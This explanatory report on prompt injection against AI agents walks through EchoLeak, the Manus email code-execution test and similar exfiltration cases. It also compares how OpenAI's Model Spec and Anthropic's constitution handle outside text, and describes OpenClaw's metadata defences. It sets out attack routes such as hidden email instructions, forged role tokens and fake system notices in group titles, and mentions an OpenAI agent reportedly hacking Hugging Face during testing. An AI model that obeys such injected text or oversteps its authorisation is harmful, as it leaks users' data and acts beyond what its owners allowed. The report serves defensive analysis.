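Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft reserved a vulnerability number for it on 9 April. The Decoder reports that Microsoft rolled out a first fix in April but that new problems surfaced in May. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports instead that a fix was ready by April but Microsoft delayed it after finding more vulnerabilities. TechSpot adds that Microsoft first tried to block EchoLeak's pathways across the affected apps, but failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and there were so many routes to block. Microsoft completed the repair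 on its own servers in May and published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim made its findings public.

There is no evidence that the flaw harmed any customer. Microsoft told Fortune that it had addressed the issue before it affected customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to the advisory, nobody had exploited it in the wild. CISA's assessment lists no exploitation either. These statements provide less independent support than their number suggests. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of answers for worried customers, cites Microsoft's confirmation for its claim that no customers were affected. Microsoft is best placed to know because it runs the service, but victims of the attack would have had very little to notice or report.

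### What Microsoft's repair left in place

Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft could fix it for everyone at once, but outsiders can't easily see what changed. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, describes two reported changes: Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from content that comes from outside, and organisations can restrict its use of external communications in some contexts.

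The first change makes it harder for an email to provide a route for leaking data, but the model can still read the email's text. The second addresses the cause more directly, because an email that Copilot doesn't retrieve can't steer its answer. However, it also makes Copilot less useful to people who rely on external email for work.

The discoverers have published conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves this way earlier. Ravia writes that, as far as his team knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. On its page for customers, Aim Security blames Copilot's default configuration and mentions that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external emails. If Microsoft added this option during the repair, as Reddy and Gujral's account suggests, both statements could be true, but of different dates. An organisation that leaves the option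 off still lets Copilot draw on outside mail and private files in the same answer.

Reddy and Gujral propose reversing that default. They would sort sources into levels of trust and draw each answer from a single level, starting with internal material and including outside content only when the user explicitly asks for it. The bookkeeper could still ask Copilot to summarise the supplier's email, but Copilot would not use a stranger's message to answer a question about the auditors' fee. They argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if email from unknown outsiders never contributes to answers about internal projects.

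The paper's own comparison of defences conflicts with this argument. It marks the internal-only default as failing against zero-click data theft, and strict browser rules and human review as succeeding. The paper calls the comparison theoretical in one place and refers to "our tests" in another, but its limitations section makes clear that the researchers ran no experiments. The marks are therefore reasoned guesses, and the argument in the text is stronger for this attack, because an email outside the model's input cannot steer the model.

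The harder problem for their proposal is deciding what counts as internal. If Copilot went by the sending domain, a supplier's email forwarded by a colleague would count as internal. A shared file can also contain text that an employee copied from a website. Sorting content by the email or file it arrives in would have stopped the email in Aim's demonstration, which came straight from outside, but it would not reliably separate outside authors from inside ones. Some questions also can't be answered without both kinds of source. For example, to check whether a supplier's invoice matches the firm's order, the bookkeeper's assistant has to consult the supplier's email and the firm's own files together.

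### Manus gave its warning after the code had run

A survey by the security company Menlo found that 36 percent of consumers had given an agent access to email. TechRadar quotes the survey in *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, an October 2026 article that describes how Salt Labs tested Manus with its Gmail connection.

Salt Labs researchers first sent an email with hidden instructions. Manus identified the instructions as malicious and told its owner. But according to the researchers, Manus had not been treating the email as passive data; "it was attempting to follow the instructions embedded within ..." and stopped only when a security mechanism recognised the action as potentially dangerous.

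The researchers then looked for content that the mechanism would not recognise in time, and eventually found some. While processing the message, Manus ran code from it in the server environment where the agent works. The code was a simple test statement, and they observed its output. Manus notified its owner about the email only after the code had run.

As with Copilot, Manus had legitimate permissions. It was allowed to read the message because the owner had connected Gmail, and it could run code because its users want it to. Neither permission lets the sender of an incoming email choose what code runs, as happened here. In EchoLeak, an outsider's email had similarly determined what data left the system.

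A detector can serve as a boundary only if the agent waits for its result before acting. In the first test, Manus's mechanism intervened in time. In the second, the warning came too late to prevent anything. Even in the first test, the mechanism had to detect the danger, because anything it missed could go ahead. A permission check, by contrast, blocks code from an email by default, even if it looks harmless, unless someone has authorised it to run.

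A late warning can still help, especially if someone can undo the action. If the bookkeeper's assistant changed the supplier's bank details on Tuesday and warned her a minute later, she would have until Friday's payments to change them back. If it had sent the firm's bank statements to a stranger, the same warning would let her alert the bank and disconnect the assistant, but she couldn't get the statements back. Running unknown code is more like the second case, because the code may have done several things before anyone reads the warning.

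Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding security problems, and says it can no longer be exploited. TechRadar does not describe the fix. If the fix only added detection for one more kind of disguise, Manus would still try to follow instructions in email unless a detector blocked them. A more thorough fix would stop email content from reaching the code environment without separate permission.

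Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier attack on Manus, which followed instructions in untrusted data and had a tool that could open part of its working environment to the internet without a person's approval. That attack used a different tool, so blocking the content that Salt Labs used would not have prevented it. Salt Labs concludes that guardrails that inspect prompts and model behaviour are necessary but insufficient, and that security must cover what the agent does with the tools and systems it can reach.

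### Ordinary bugs or a consequence of the design

There is a reasonable case for treating EchoLeak as an ordinary bug. It had a vulnerability number, a severity score and a fix, and part of the attack chain was a familiar kind of web security flaw. Ravia himself describes the failure of the browser rule as a traditional vulnerability. If the approved Microsoft service had blocked requests to outside addresses, the demonstrated zero-click version would have failed. Manus also had a specific gap that its makers could close.

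Aim's researchers told Fortune that EchoLeak instead comes from a fundamental design flaw in agents based on language models, and compared it to the software flaws of the 1990s that let attackers take control of people's devices. Aim had a commercial reason to describe the problem broadly, since it also sells protection for other companies' agents, and Microsoft had an equally obvious reason to prefer a problem it had already fixed. If a few faulty filters were the cause, repairing them should have mostly ended the problem, but if the cause was letting outside text direct a model that holds private data, similar attacks should keep appearing with other ways of getting data out.

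Similar attacks have kept appearing. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, called the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. He attributes these attacks to what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The Record describes ShadowLeak, in which an email to a Gmail user led OpenAI's Deep Research agent to send out personal information. The researchers behind it noted that the same approach could work through Google Drive, Dropbox, SharePoint or any other connection that feeds text to the agent. OpenAI fixed the ShadowLeak flaw.

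In January 2026 the same pattern appeared in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, reports that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one untrusted email got the assistant to send an attacker the content of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages. The data left through an approved Google domain, much as Copilot's had left through a Microsoft one. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and issued a fix. Willison names the rule that approved the Google domain as the root cause, which is surprising from the person who described the trifecta, because that rule doesn't explain why a stranger's email could direct the assistant to collect the data in the first place.

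Microsoft's later advisories offer weaker support for the design explanation. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) has the same title as the advisory for EchoLeak and describes a command injection with nearly the same effect. Another advisory with that title covers a third flaw, CVE-2026-26129. The shared title shows that Copilot has continued to have flaws that disclose information, but the attacks may have worked quite differently.

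A count of advisories can also miss cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that three vendors paid researchers for prompt-injection findings in their agents without publishing advisories or assigning vulnerability numbers. Without advisories, customers running older versions might never learn they were exposed. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, at first dismissed one finding as a known issue it could not reproduce, then paid $500 for it.

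EchoLeak relied on ordinary bugs that let data leave and on a design that let a stranger's email influence Copilot's answer. If those bugs had been fixed so that no data could leave, the email could still have shaped the answer and misled the bookkeeper, as in Barracuda's invoice example. If the email had been kept out of the model's input, the permissive Microsoft service would still have been a flaw, but this attack could not have used it.

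That design is common because it makes these products useful. Fowler, a software developer who both wants and fears such an assistant, writes in *Agentic Email* that direct access to a mailbox supplies all three parts of the trifecta, because a mailbox contains strangers' messages and private ones, and it can send mail. The Next Web makes the same point about the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack. It also cites a study by the security company PromptArmor, which tracked 2,517 connectors and found that one changed every nine minutes on average. Even a careful review of what a firm's assistant can reach may therefore be out of date within days.

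It may still be possible to defend against the problem even though it is a consequence of design. Ravia compares it to stack overflows, an old kind of flaw in which a program writes past the end of a reserved area of memory. Engineers developed "stack canaries", values placed in memory that reveal such an overwrite, and in most circumstances these made exploitation impossible even in programs that still contained the mistake. He hopes for a similar protection that detects when a stranger's text reaches private data. A canary works because the program checks a known value before it continues. An assistant has no such value to check, so it would need a reliable record of which words came from whom. Data-flow systems such as CaMeL try to keep such a record.

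## OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution: which text may give orders

OpenAI sets out whose instructions its models should follow in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants them to behave. Anthropic does the same for its Claude models in a constitution. Under either document, the bookkeeper's assistant should not take orders from a supplier's email. But both companies have to let some outside text direct the model, because people often ask assistants to follow a setup guide, a style sheet or a colleague's list of corrections.

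### Levels of authority

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since 2024. In the edition of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by where they come from:

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec alone; no message can override them | Never help anyone build a biological weapon |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Stricter rules for younger users |
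| Developer | The company that builds an application on the model, and some defaults in the Spec | Discuss only this firm's accounts |
| User | The person using the application, and some defaults in the Spec | Handle this morning's supplier mail |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context alone can override | Don't swear, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |
| No authority | Tool outputs, the model's own messages, quoted or untrusted text, images | The supplier's email |

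OpenAI reserves the system level for itself. The rules of a firm that deploys an assistant therefore rank as developer instructions.

To work out which instructions apply to a request, the model should go through three steps:

1. Collect the candidates, which are all the instructions in the Spec and all those in unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages.
2. Give each candidate the level of the section or message that contains it.
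3. Drop any candidate that conflicts with the wording or intent of an applicable higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake.

The model then follows the remaining instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints but never full solutions, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model disregards the student's demand because it conflicts with the developer's higher-ranking instruction, and offers a hint. Lower-ranking text also can't change how the model interprets a higher-ranking rule, whether through a command, a moral appeal or a clever argument about what the rule means.

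A problem arises when an instruction gets its authority level from the message that contains it. The application sets each message's role, and the model cannot change it, so the role is good evidence of the slot in which text arrived but weaker evidence of who wrote it. OpenAI defines the user role as including input from end users, but also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A user message can therefore have user-level authority but contain text the user did not write.

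### Text that starts with no authority

OpenAI addresses this mainly by giving quoted text no authority by default. Quoted text includes anything in quotation marks, in JSON, XML or YAML (formats that programs use to label data), or in special untrusted_text blocks. Attached files, images and tool outputs also have no authority by default. The model should treat any instructions it finds in these places as information.

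Quoted text has no authority in any message, including a developer's. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer uses the model to sort spam from genuine comments on a blog post. One comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a statement to language models that it is not spam. The comment appears in a developer message, the highest-ranking kind that anyone outside OpenAI can write, but the developer has put it in quotation marks, so the model should give that statement no weight and classify the comment as spam.

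Ordinary quotation marks offer little protection because a commenter can type them too. JSON and XML offer more because software has to escape certain characters, rewriting them so that the inserted text cannot end its own block early. OpenAI advises developers to use untrusted_text blocks where they are available and YAML, JSON or XML otherwise. It warns that without this formatting, it may be extremely difficult for the model to distinguish injected instructions from the developer's own.

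The first edition of the Spec already contained the basic rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes it from that edition, in which OpenAI ranked instructions from platform to developer to user to tool. A separate level with no authority is clearer, because last place in a ranking might suggest that a tool's instructions count whenever no higher-ranked instruction conflicts with them.

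### A pasted article and an altered wiki page

Quotation marks can't separate pasted text from the user's instructions if the user leaves them out. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help summarising an article about productivity in an email to their team, and pastes the article below the request without quotation marks. A postscript at the end contains a request for the assistant to search the user's mail for a sensitive identifier and forward any matches to an outside address.

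A model that applied the three steps mechanically would obey the postscript, because unquoted plain text in a user message has user-level authority and users are allowed to forward their own mail. OpenAI therefore adds that the model should try to infer where pasted material begins and ends, and treat it as if the user had quoted it. This is especially important when the user might not have noticed the instruction, or when following it could have irreversible effects.

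Such an inference can be wrong in either direction. People do add postscripts to their own messages, and some do want old emails forwarded. In OpenAI's preferred answer, the assistant drafts the team email, points out the odd request, and asks whether the user wants it or whether it came with the copied text. It sends nothing unless the user asks again, which would remove the doubt about authorship because this time the user would have typed the request.

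In OpenAI's wiki example, the request clearly comes from the user, who explains that the company's IT department has updated its procedures on the internal wiki and tells the assistant to follow the instructions on that page for the team's accounts. The assistant opens the right page on the right site, but somebody has altered it. The page now mixes ordinary security advice with directions to turn off two-factor authentication (the second login step) and give outside accounts administrative access.

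The user did delegate authority, but to whatever text the assistant found at an address, which they expected the IT department to have written. Anyone who could edit the page could use that authority. The user could have avoided this by approving one fixed version of the text, but they would have had to read it first, and people often delegate a page to an assistant to avoid reading it. OpenAI wants the assistant to describe what it found, explain why the directions look wrong, and get confirmation before changing anything.

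OpenAI gives no formula for when to ask, but a rough comparison of costs explains both answers. Let p be the probability that the user wants the instruction carried out, B the loss if the assistant ignores an instruction the user wanted, and H the harm if it carries out one the user did not want. The expected costs are:

- ignoring the instruction: p × B
- obeying it: (1 − p) × H
- asking: c, the cost of the interruption

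Asking is best when c is smaller than both of the other losses. If the harm would be ten thousand times as bad as the interruption, obeying is better than asking only when the model is more than 99.99 percent sure that the instruction is legitimate. Nobody could be that sure about a stray postscript or an order to disable a login check.

With the article, p is so low that silently skipping the postscript would do very little harm, and the main reason to ask is to let the user know they have copied something hostile. With the wiki page, however, ignoring everything would mean abandoning a task the user plainly wanted done.

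The comparison depends on the user answering correctly, which is more doubtful for the wiki page. A user who has never read the page cannot confirm its contents from memory and would have to contact the IT department, preferably using a phone number from another source. Frequent questions also make the answers worse. OpenAI warns that too many confirmations could train users to approve everything automatically.

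OpenAI also made the wiki example easy. Turning off two-factor authentication contradicts what almost every IT department advises, so a capable model could notice that something is wrong. If the intruder had only changed a download address, the page would have looked normal. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the February 2025 edition, criticizes OpenAI for often assuming the "most convenient world", and that general criticism fits this example. The supplier's new bank details are a harder case.

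### Documents full of instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec gives two slightly different rules for outside text. Under its three-step procedure, the model should ignore such text unless someone has delegated authority to the text. Under its more detailed rule, the model should treat instructions in the text as information. The bookkeeper's assistant would then tell her that the supplier had emailed to ask for a change, and would leave the record alone, whereas an assistant that ignored the email would never tell her about the request.

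The second version has to be right, because most useful documents contain instructions. Recipes and installation guides are almost entirely instructions, and an invoice tells the customer how much to pay and by when. An assistant that ignored all of this would be useless, but treating instructions as information instead of commands does not make the text safe to use.

OpenAI also gives an example of this, in which a user asks whether they qualify for a US tax credit and provides their income and social security number. The assistant finds a web page that recommends an instant check, which involves opening a web address containing both figures. The advice is aimed at taxpayers, and a person might well follow it, so an assistant that only looked for commands aimed at language models would see nothing wrong. In the preferred response, the assistant keeps looking for better sources and explains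 how to check with the tax authority, without sending the user's details anywhere. To respond this way, the assistant has to consider what the proposed action would do with the data and who would receive it.

Someone with authority can also give a piece of outside text limited influence. In another example, a developer running customer service for a shop forbids the model to offer free shipping. The developer's message quotes the customer's communication preferences, with an instruction to use them for style and disregard anything that affects substance. The customer has asked for a particular thank-you line at the end of every reply and for any shipping discount they request. OpenAI's preferred answer refuses free shipping and ends with the thank-you line. OpenAI marks an answer as wrong if it grants the shipping or leaves out the thank-you line.

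That works because the developer wrote down the limit. Users seldom do, so OpenAI added guidance on implicit delegation in October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The main example is a project's AGENTS.md file, which contains directions for AI coding agents. A user who asks for a new feature normally expects the agent to follow the file, even if they never mention it.

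The file reaches the model as a tool output, so it starts with no authority and gains some from the user's request. OpenAI asks the model to ignore any instructions in it that are clearly unrelated to the task and to follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If the user may have intended an instruction but it could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently.

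Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model deciding how much to trust a text should consider where it came from and how much the user probably knows about it and controls it. In OpenAI's comparison, an AGENTS.md file in the current project deserves more trust than a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. This is a sensible way to guess what a user intended, but a file's location doesn't make its contents trustworthy. The user may have copied the project from a stranger, and attackers do plant instructions in AGENTS.md files.

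Delegation therefore reopens the gap that the no-authority level was meant to close. Anyone who can write in the delegated place can use the authority, and the person who delegated it often doesn't know who that is. The rule about serious side effects limits the damage, provided that the model recognises them. This works reasonably well for the bookkeeper. Even if she has told the assistant to deal with anything from suppliers, it should ask her before changing a supplier's bank details, because the change could send a large payment to a criminal.

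### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. The new edition groups its guidance under five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also updated the chain of command, its system of authority levels, and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

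In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi found the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. OpenAI did change its list of risks. In 2025 the list mentioned hidden instructions on a website as one way a model might end up with the wrong goal. It now has a separate category for manipulation by third parties, alongside failures that originate with GPT and harmful instructions from users or developers. This seems an improvement, since an outsider's attack calls for different defences from a model's misunderstanding. OpenAI also added a note that GPT should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or performing it indirectly.

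In 2025, the Model Spec required the model to control and communicate side effects, such as sending an email, deleting a file or spending money. This was a root-level rule, which no user could override. It is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override, although Infobae reports that the new edition has clearer guidance on authorisation. thezvi regrets the demotion but cites an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already do.

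That is probably true when the model knows which words are the user's. The pasted article is a harder case because, if the model mistakes a stranger's text for the user's, the stranger can now supply both the request and the instruction that waives caution about it. Under the 2025 edition, the waiver would have failed even if the model had made the same mistake. A model that correctly infers where the article begins and ends is safe under either edition.

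Some of the new examples deal with what a user's delegation allows the model to do. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means necessary. The airline's customer service says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

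Another example in Clubic's account closely resembles the bookkeeper's problem. A user has allowed the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices without asking, as long as they are under $5,000. The model must still stop if the bank details are in doubt. A spending limit alone would let the payment through, but the user gave permission assuming, without saying so, that the money would go to the supplier.

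### Anthropic's principals

Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude has three kinds of principals, meaning parties whose instructions it should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Other people, other AI agents, documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but it should take into account that the email contains them when it decides how to act on its principals' guidance.

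This avoids the ambiguity in OpenAI's "ignore". Claude can tell the bookkeeper that her supplier wants a change, and draft a reply, without treating the supplier's message as an order.

Anthropic's constitution also explains the case of the pasted article more directly. Under OpenAI's procedure, the article's postscript gets user-level authority because it arrives in a user message, then loses it when the model infers that the user was quoting. Under Anthropic's constitution, the article's author was never a principal, wherever the text appeared. Who wrote the text is the better question, but it is harder to answer because software can record that text arrived in a user message but not who composed it. Claude has to infer the author from the same context an OpenAI model would use, so both documents leave much the same judgment to the model.

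The constitution also asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, which does not normally step into conversations. Otherwise, anyone could gain the most trusted position by typing the company's name. In OpenAI's Model Spec, root-level instructions come only from the Spec itself, so a live message cannot add one, whoever sent it. In one of its examples, a system message describes a special test mode in which the model should ignore all safety policies, and the right response is still to refuse. An attacker therefore gains less by impersonating OpenAI, because even a genuine message from the company could not lift root-level rules.

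Anthropic says Claude should treat an approval relayed by an AI agent that has no authority to give it as a report that the approval was given, and should check a consequential approval against other information. Suppose an agent tells Claude that the bookkeeper has approved the new bank details. Even if the agent has an authenticated connection to Claude and is reporting honestly, it may have drawn that conclusion from a supplier's email, and the bookkeeper may not have approved the change.

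Commentators disagree about whether the two companies' documents are becoming more alike. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the October 2026 revision as an echo of Anthropic's approach. thezvi thinks the contrast may have widened, because OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. This difference matters less when a message's authorship is unclear, because a conscientious character does not help a model that mistakes the supplier's words for the bookkeeper's.

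### Rules without enforcement

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 edition of its Model Spec that "our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec." CNA reports that OpenAI made a similar admission about the 2026 edition and plans to explore new training methods. Some of the gap is deliberate, because OpenAI usually aims for the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says its main audience is people, not the model.

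The same article gives four reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind a revision, may accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and can never cover every situation. A model may also produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and behave differently in new situations. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured compliance of 72 to 89 percent across six OpenAI models, using everyday prompts without deliberate tricks.

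Of the four, limited coverage and wrong reasons are the most worrying for outside text, because an attacker can search for situations that training missed. A model that has only learned to recognise familiar attacks, as Ye and colleagues suspect, would be giving the right answers for the wrong reason. No separate program carries out OpenAI's three steps, so the model that reads the supplier's email must also decide that the email has no authority.

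An AI system may break a clear rule even when no outside text prompts it to. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec already banned hacking unless applicable instructions explicitly authorised it. CNA notes that the 2026 revision followed growing scrutiny after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face during testing.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports on guidance led by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. "The model is never the control," they write. Rather than relying on written instructions for security, they want ordinary access rules to filter data before it reaches the model, and a policy engine to check every tool call and refuse any that no rule permits.

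Access rules alone would not stop the change to the supplier's bank details, since the bookkeeper is allowed to make it herself. But like Barracuda, they also want a person to approve high-impact actions, even when the system is confident. That check applies whether or not the model can tell who wrote the email, provided the firm has classed a change of bank details as high-impact.

Software could enforce one idea in the Spec, which OpenAI calls a scope of autonomy. The assistant and user should agree on this scope before a long task, setting out permitted goals, acceptable side effects and the points at which the assistant must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording it in a semi-structured form, with fields for allowed tools, maximum cost and finishing time, so that the platform can validate and enforce it. The bookkeeper's record might allow the assistant to read mail and enter invoices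 but not to edit bank details. Software could enforce those limits even after the model had mistaken the supplier's words for the bookkeeper's, as long as the model could not rewrite the record.

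## OpenClaw: server-written metadata and the webhooks that reached the system channel

Software can enforce limits on an agent only if it keeps its own facts separate from the text that strangers write. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices, tries to keep them separate. In 2026 its developers published a series of advisories about places where this had failed and an outsider's words were labelled as the software's own.

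An owner can connect OpenClaw to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Slack and Discord, to a mailbox, and to webhooks, which are messages one program automatically sends another when something happens. A central program called the gateway receives everything from these sources, controls who may talk to the assistant, and assembles the model's input. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, and, if it has access to a chat app, send messages to anyone. When a stranger sends the assistant a direct message, the gateway by default replies with a pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves the code.

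### Trusted and untrusted metadata

Suppose the bookkeeper runs OpenClaw and adds it to a WhatsApp group with two suppliers. When someone in the group addresses the assistant, the gateway gives the model some facts about the message, such as which app it came through and who sent it. Code in inbound-meta.ts puts some of these facts in a block of trusted metadata in the system message. The block begins with an instruction to treat its contents as authoritative. The code puts the rest in several blocks at the start of the user-role message, under headings that include the word "untrusted".

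| Information | Where the gateway puts it | Who determines the value |
|---|---|---|
| App that carried the message | Trusted block | The gateway |
| Chat type, such as direct or group | Trusted block | The gateway |
| Account that the assistant uses | Trusted block | The owner, when connecting the app |
| Formatting rules for the app | Trusted block | The developers of the code for that app |
| Message and chat identifiers | Untrusted block | The chat app |
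| Sender's display name | Untrusted block | The sender |
| Group title | Untrusted block | Anyone who can rename the group |
| Quoted messages and recent history | Untrusted block | Whoever wrote them |

The identifiers are in an untrusted block, even though one of them, the account number that WhatsApp attaches to each message, is the best evidence of who is speaking. A group member can change their display name at will but can't easily change that number.

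Part of the reason is cost. Model providers can save their processing of the beginning of an input and reuse it when the next input begins with the same tokens. The system message comes first, so a message number that changes every time would force the provider to process everything after it again. The release notes for OpenClaw 2026.2.21 give this as the reason for moving the message and sender identifiers out of the system metadata, and nobody had found those identifiers unreliable. The heading "untrusted" therefore means that a block may contain an outsider's text, though some of its values come from the chat app or the gateway itself.

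Labelling genuine metadata as untrusted does little harm. If the model disregards a genuine message number, it might attach its reply to the wrong message. Disregarding a genuine sender's identity would matter more if the model alone decided who had authority, but in OpenClaw ordinary code makes part of that decision. For example, the gateway checks the sender against its own lists before it honours a typed command. Labelling untrusted content as trusted does much more harm, because the system message instructs the model to treat whatever is in the trusted block as true.

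The gateway adds the untrusted blocks to the stored user message so that the model receives them, and OpenClaw strips them out before displaying the chat in its own apps. This keeps the conversation readable, but someone who scrolls back to find out why the assistant behaved strangely won't see everything the model received.

### A group title that imitates a system notice

Suppose one of the suppliers renames the WhatsApp group, giving it a title that looks like a notice from OpenClaw that this supplier has become an administrator of the assistant.

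The gateway puts the group's title in a field called group_subject, inside an untrusted block in the user-role message. The trusted block contains only the facts that the channel is WhatsApp and the chat is a group. The code that builds the trusted block never reads the title, so the title cannot add anything to that block.

The supplier might then try to write a title that breaks out of its own block. The block is in JSON and sits between code fences, which are rows of three backticks that mark off code from ordinary text. Four measures work against a breakout:

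- **JSON encoding** escapes the title, so it cannot close its own field and start another one.
- **Neutralised code fences** stop the title from ending the fenced section early, which would make the rest of it look like something the bookkeeper typed. The software inserts an invisible character after the first backtick to break up any row of three.
- **Length limits** cut each string at 2,000 characters and include at most 20 earlier messages, so that a huge title or a flood of chatter cannot crowd out the actual request.
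- **Stripped role tokens** prevent the title from forging the reserved markers between speakers.

The last of these matters most for people who run their own models. According to OpenClaw, hosted providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already clean the requests they receive, but some self-hosted servers convert a typed look-alike into the real marker. A title containing one could then end the user's turn and open a counterfeit system message, and the "untrusted" heading would no longer cover what followed. OpenClaw removes look-alikes of six model families' markers from outside content and metadata. It also sensibly recommends server settings that split or escape such tokens, since a model with new markers would presumably stay exposed until someone added them to the list.

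The length limits are loose. A convincing notice needs only one sentence, and the limits allow twenty messages of 2,000 characters each, or 40,000 characters in total.

Even when all four measures work, the model still reads that sentence inside a genuine user turn, so the role markers cannot help it tell the title from the bookkeeper's request. Only the heading and the JSON show where the text came from. A model that follows OpenAI's rules would give quoted JSON no authority and would ignore the supplier's promotion. But Ye and colleagues found that how a text sounds can outweigh the marker around it, and a heading in plain words is a weaker signal than a reserved marker.

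### Wrapping for emails, web pages and files

OpenClaw wraps text from emails, web pages and attached files separately. It puts a marker before and after the text, states that the source is external, and in most cases adds a security notice.

If the markers were fixed, the sender of an email could type the closing one and continue as if outside the wrapper. According to OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, each pair of markers contains a random string that the sender cannot know when writing the email, and the software also looks for imitation markers that use look-alike letters or unusual spacing.

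OpenClaw decides whether to apply the wrapper based on who could have written the text. If a program sends the assistant a file, OpenClaw treats the contents as external even if the gateway decodes the file on the owner's machine. The documentation also warns that webhook contents are untrusted even when a system the owner controls delivers them.

OpenClaw's developers rate the remaining risk from indirect prompt injection as high, because the model may ignore the wrapper. They rate the risk of text escaping from the wrapper as medium, because people regularly discover new ways to make this happen. They also provide settings that turn the wrapping off, including one for Gmail, and advise owners to use these only for short debugging sessions.

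Each Gmail message that arrives through a webhook gets a separate session, so the agent handling one email cannot read the conversation about another, but it still has all its usual tools. OpenClaw therefore suggests routing untrusted mail to a reader agent without dangerous tools, which summarises it for the main agent. The owner has to restrict contact between the two, because by default any agent may message any other. The reader agent's summary can also pass on the supplier's request in different words, much as Gemini's calendar agent passed hostile event titles to the model that planned its tasks.

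### Outsiders' text under a trusted label

The first advisory concerned Slack, where each channel has a topic, a short description that ordinary members can often edit. In versions before 2026.2.3, OpenClaw could copy the topic into the system prompt. NVD's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the result as untrusted metadata treated as "higher-trust system input". The flaw affected only owners who had enabled the Slack connection.

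The advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026) has "remote code execution" in its title, yet rates the flaw as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The score assumes a difficult attack by somebody who already has some access, with limited harm to data. That seems fair for an assistant that only chats, but it is harder to defend for one that can run shell commands, where the same topic could lead to the code execution named in the title.

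Later that month, OpenClaw deliberately did nearly the same thing with Discord. Version 2026.2.21 added Discord channel topics to the trusted metadata at the start of each new session. The record of the change, OpenClaw's *Discord*, shows that the developers also edited the comment telling programmers to keep the system metadata "strictly free of attacker-controlled strings". They added an exception for text "explicitly opted into", with Discord topics as the example. But the new code included the topic automatically, so any opting in was done by the developers, not the owner.

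Putting the channel topic in the trusted block had some justification, because the topic helps the assistant understand what a conversation is about, and on a server that the owner runs, the owner probably wrote it. On anyone else's server, it is a stranger's text. The topic already appeared in an untrusted block, so the second copy gave the model no new information, only a reason to believe the text. The same release that added this free-text field to the trusted block also moved the software-generated message identifiers out of it. A later version of inbound-meta.ts has no topic field, and the comment no longer includes the exception.

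Text can also gain undue authority without reaching the system prompt. OpenClaw lets one session send messages to another, and it used to store them in the user role with no record of their origin. According to GitLab's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026), the receiving agent could mistake them for direct instructions from the end user. If one session had read the supplier's email and passed some of it on, another could receive the supplier's request as if the bookkeeper had typed it. Version 2026.2.12 fixes this.

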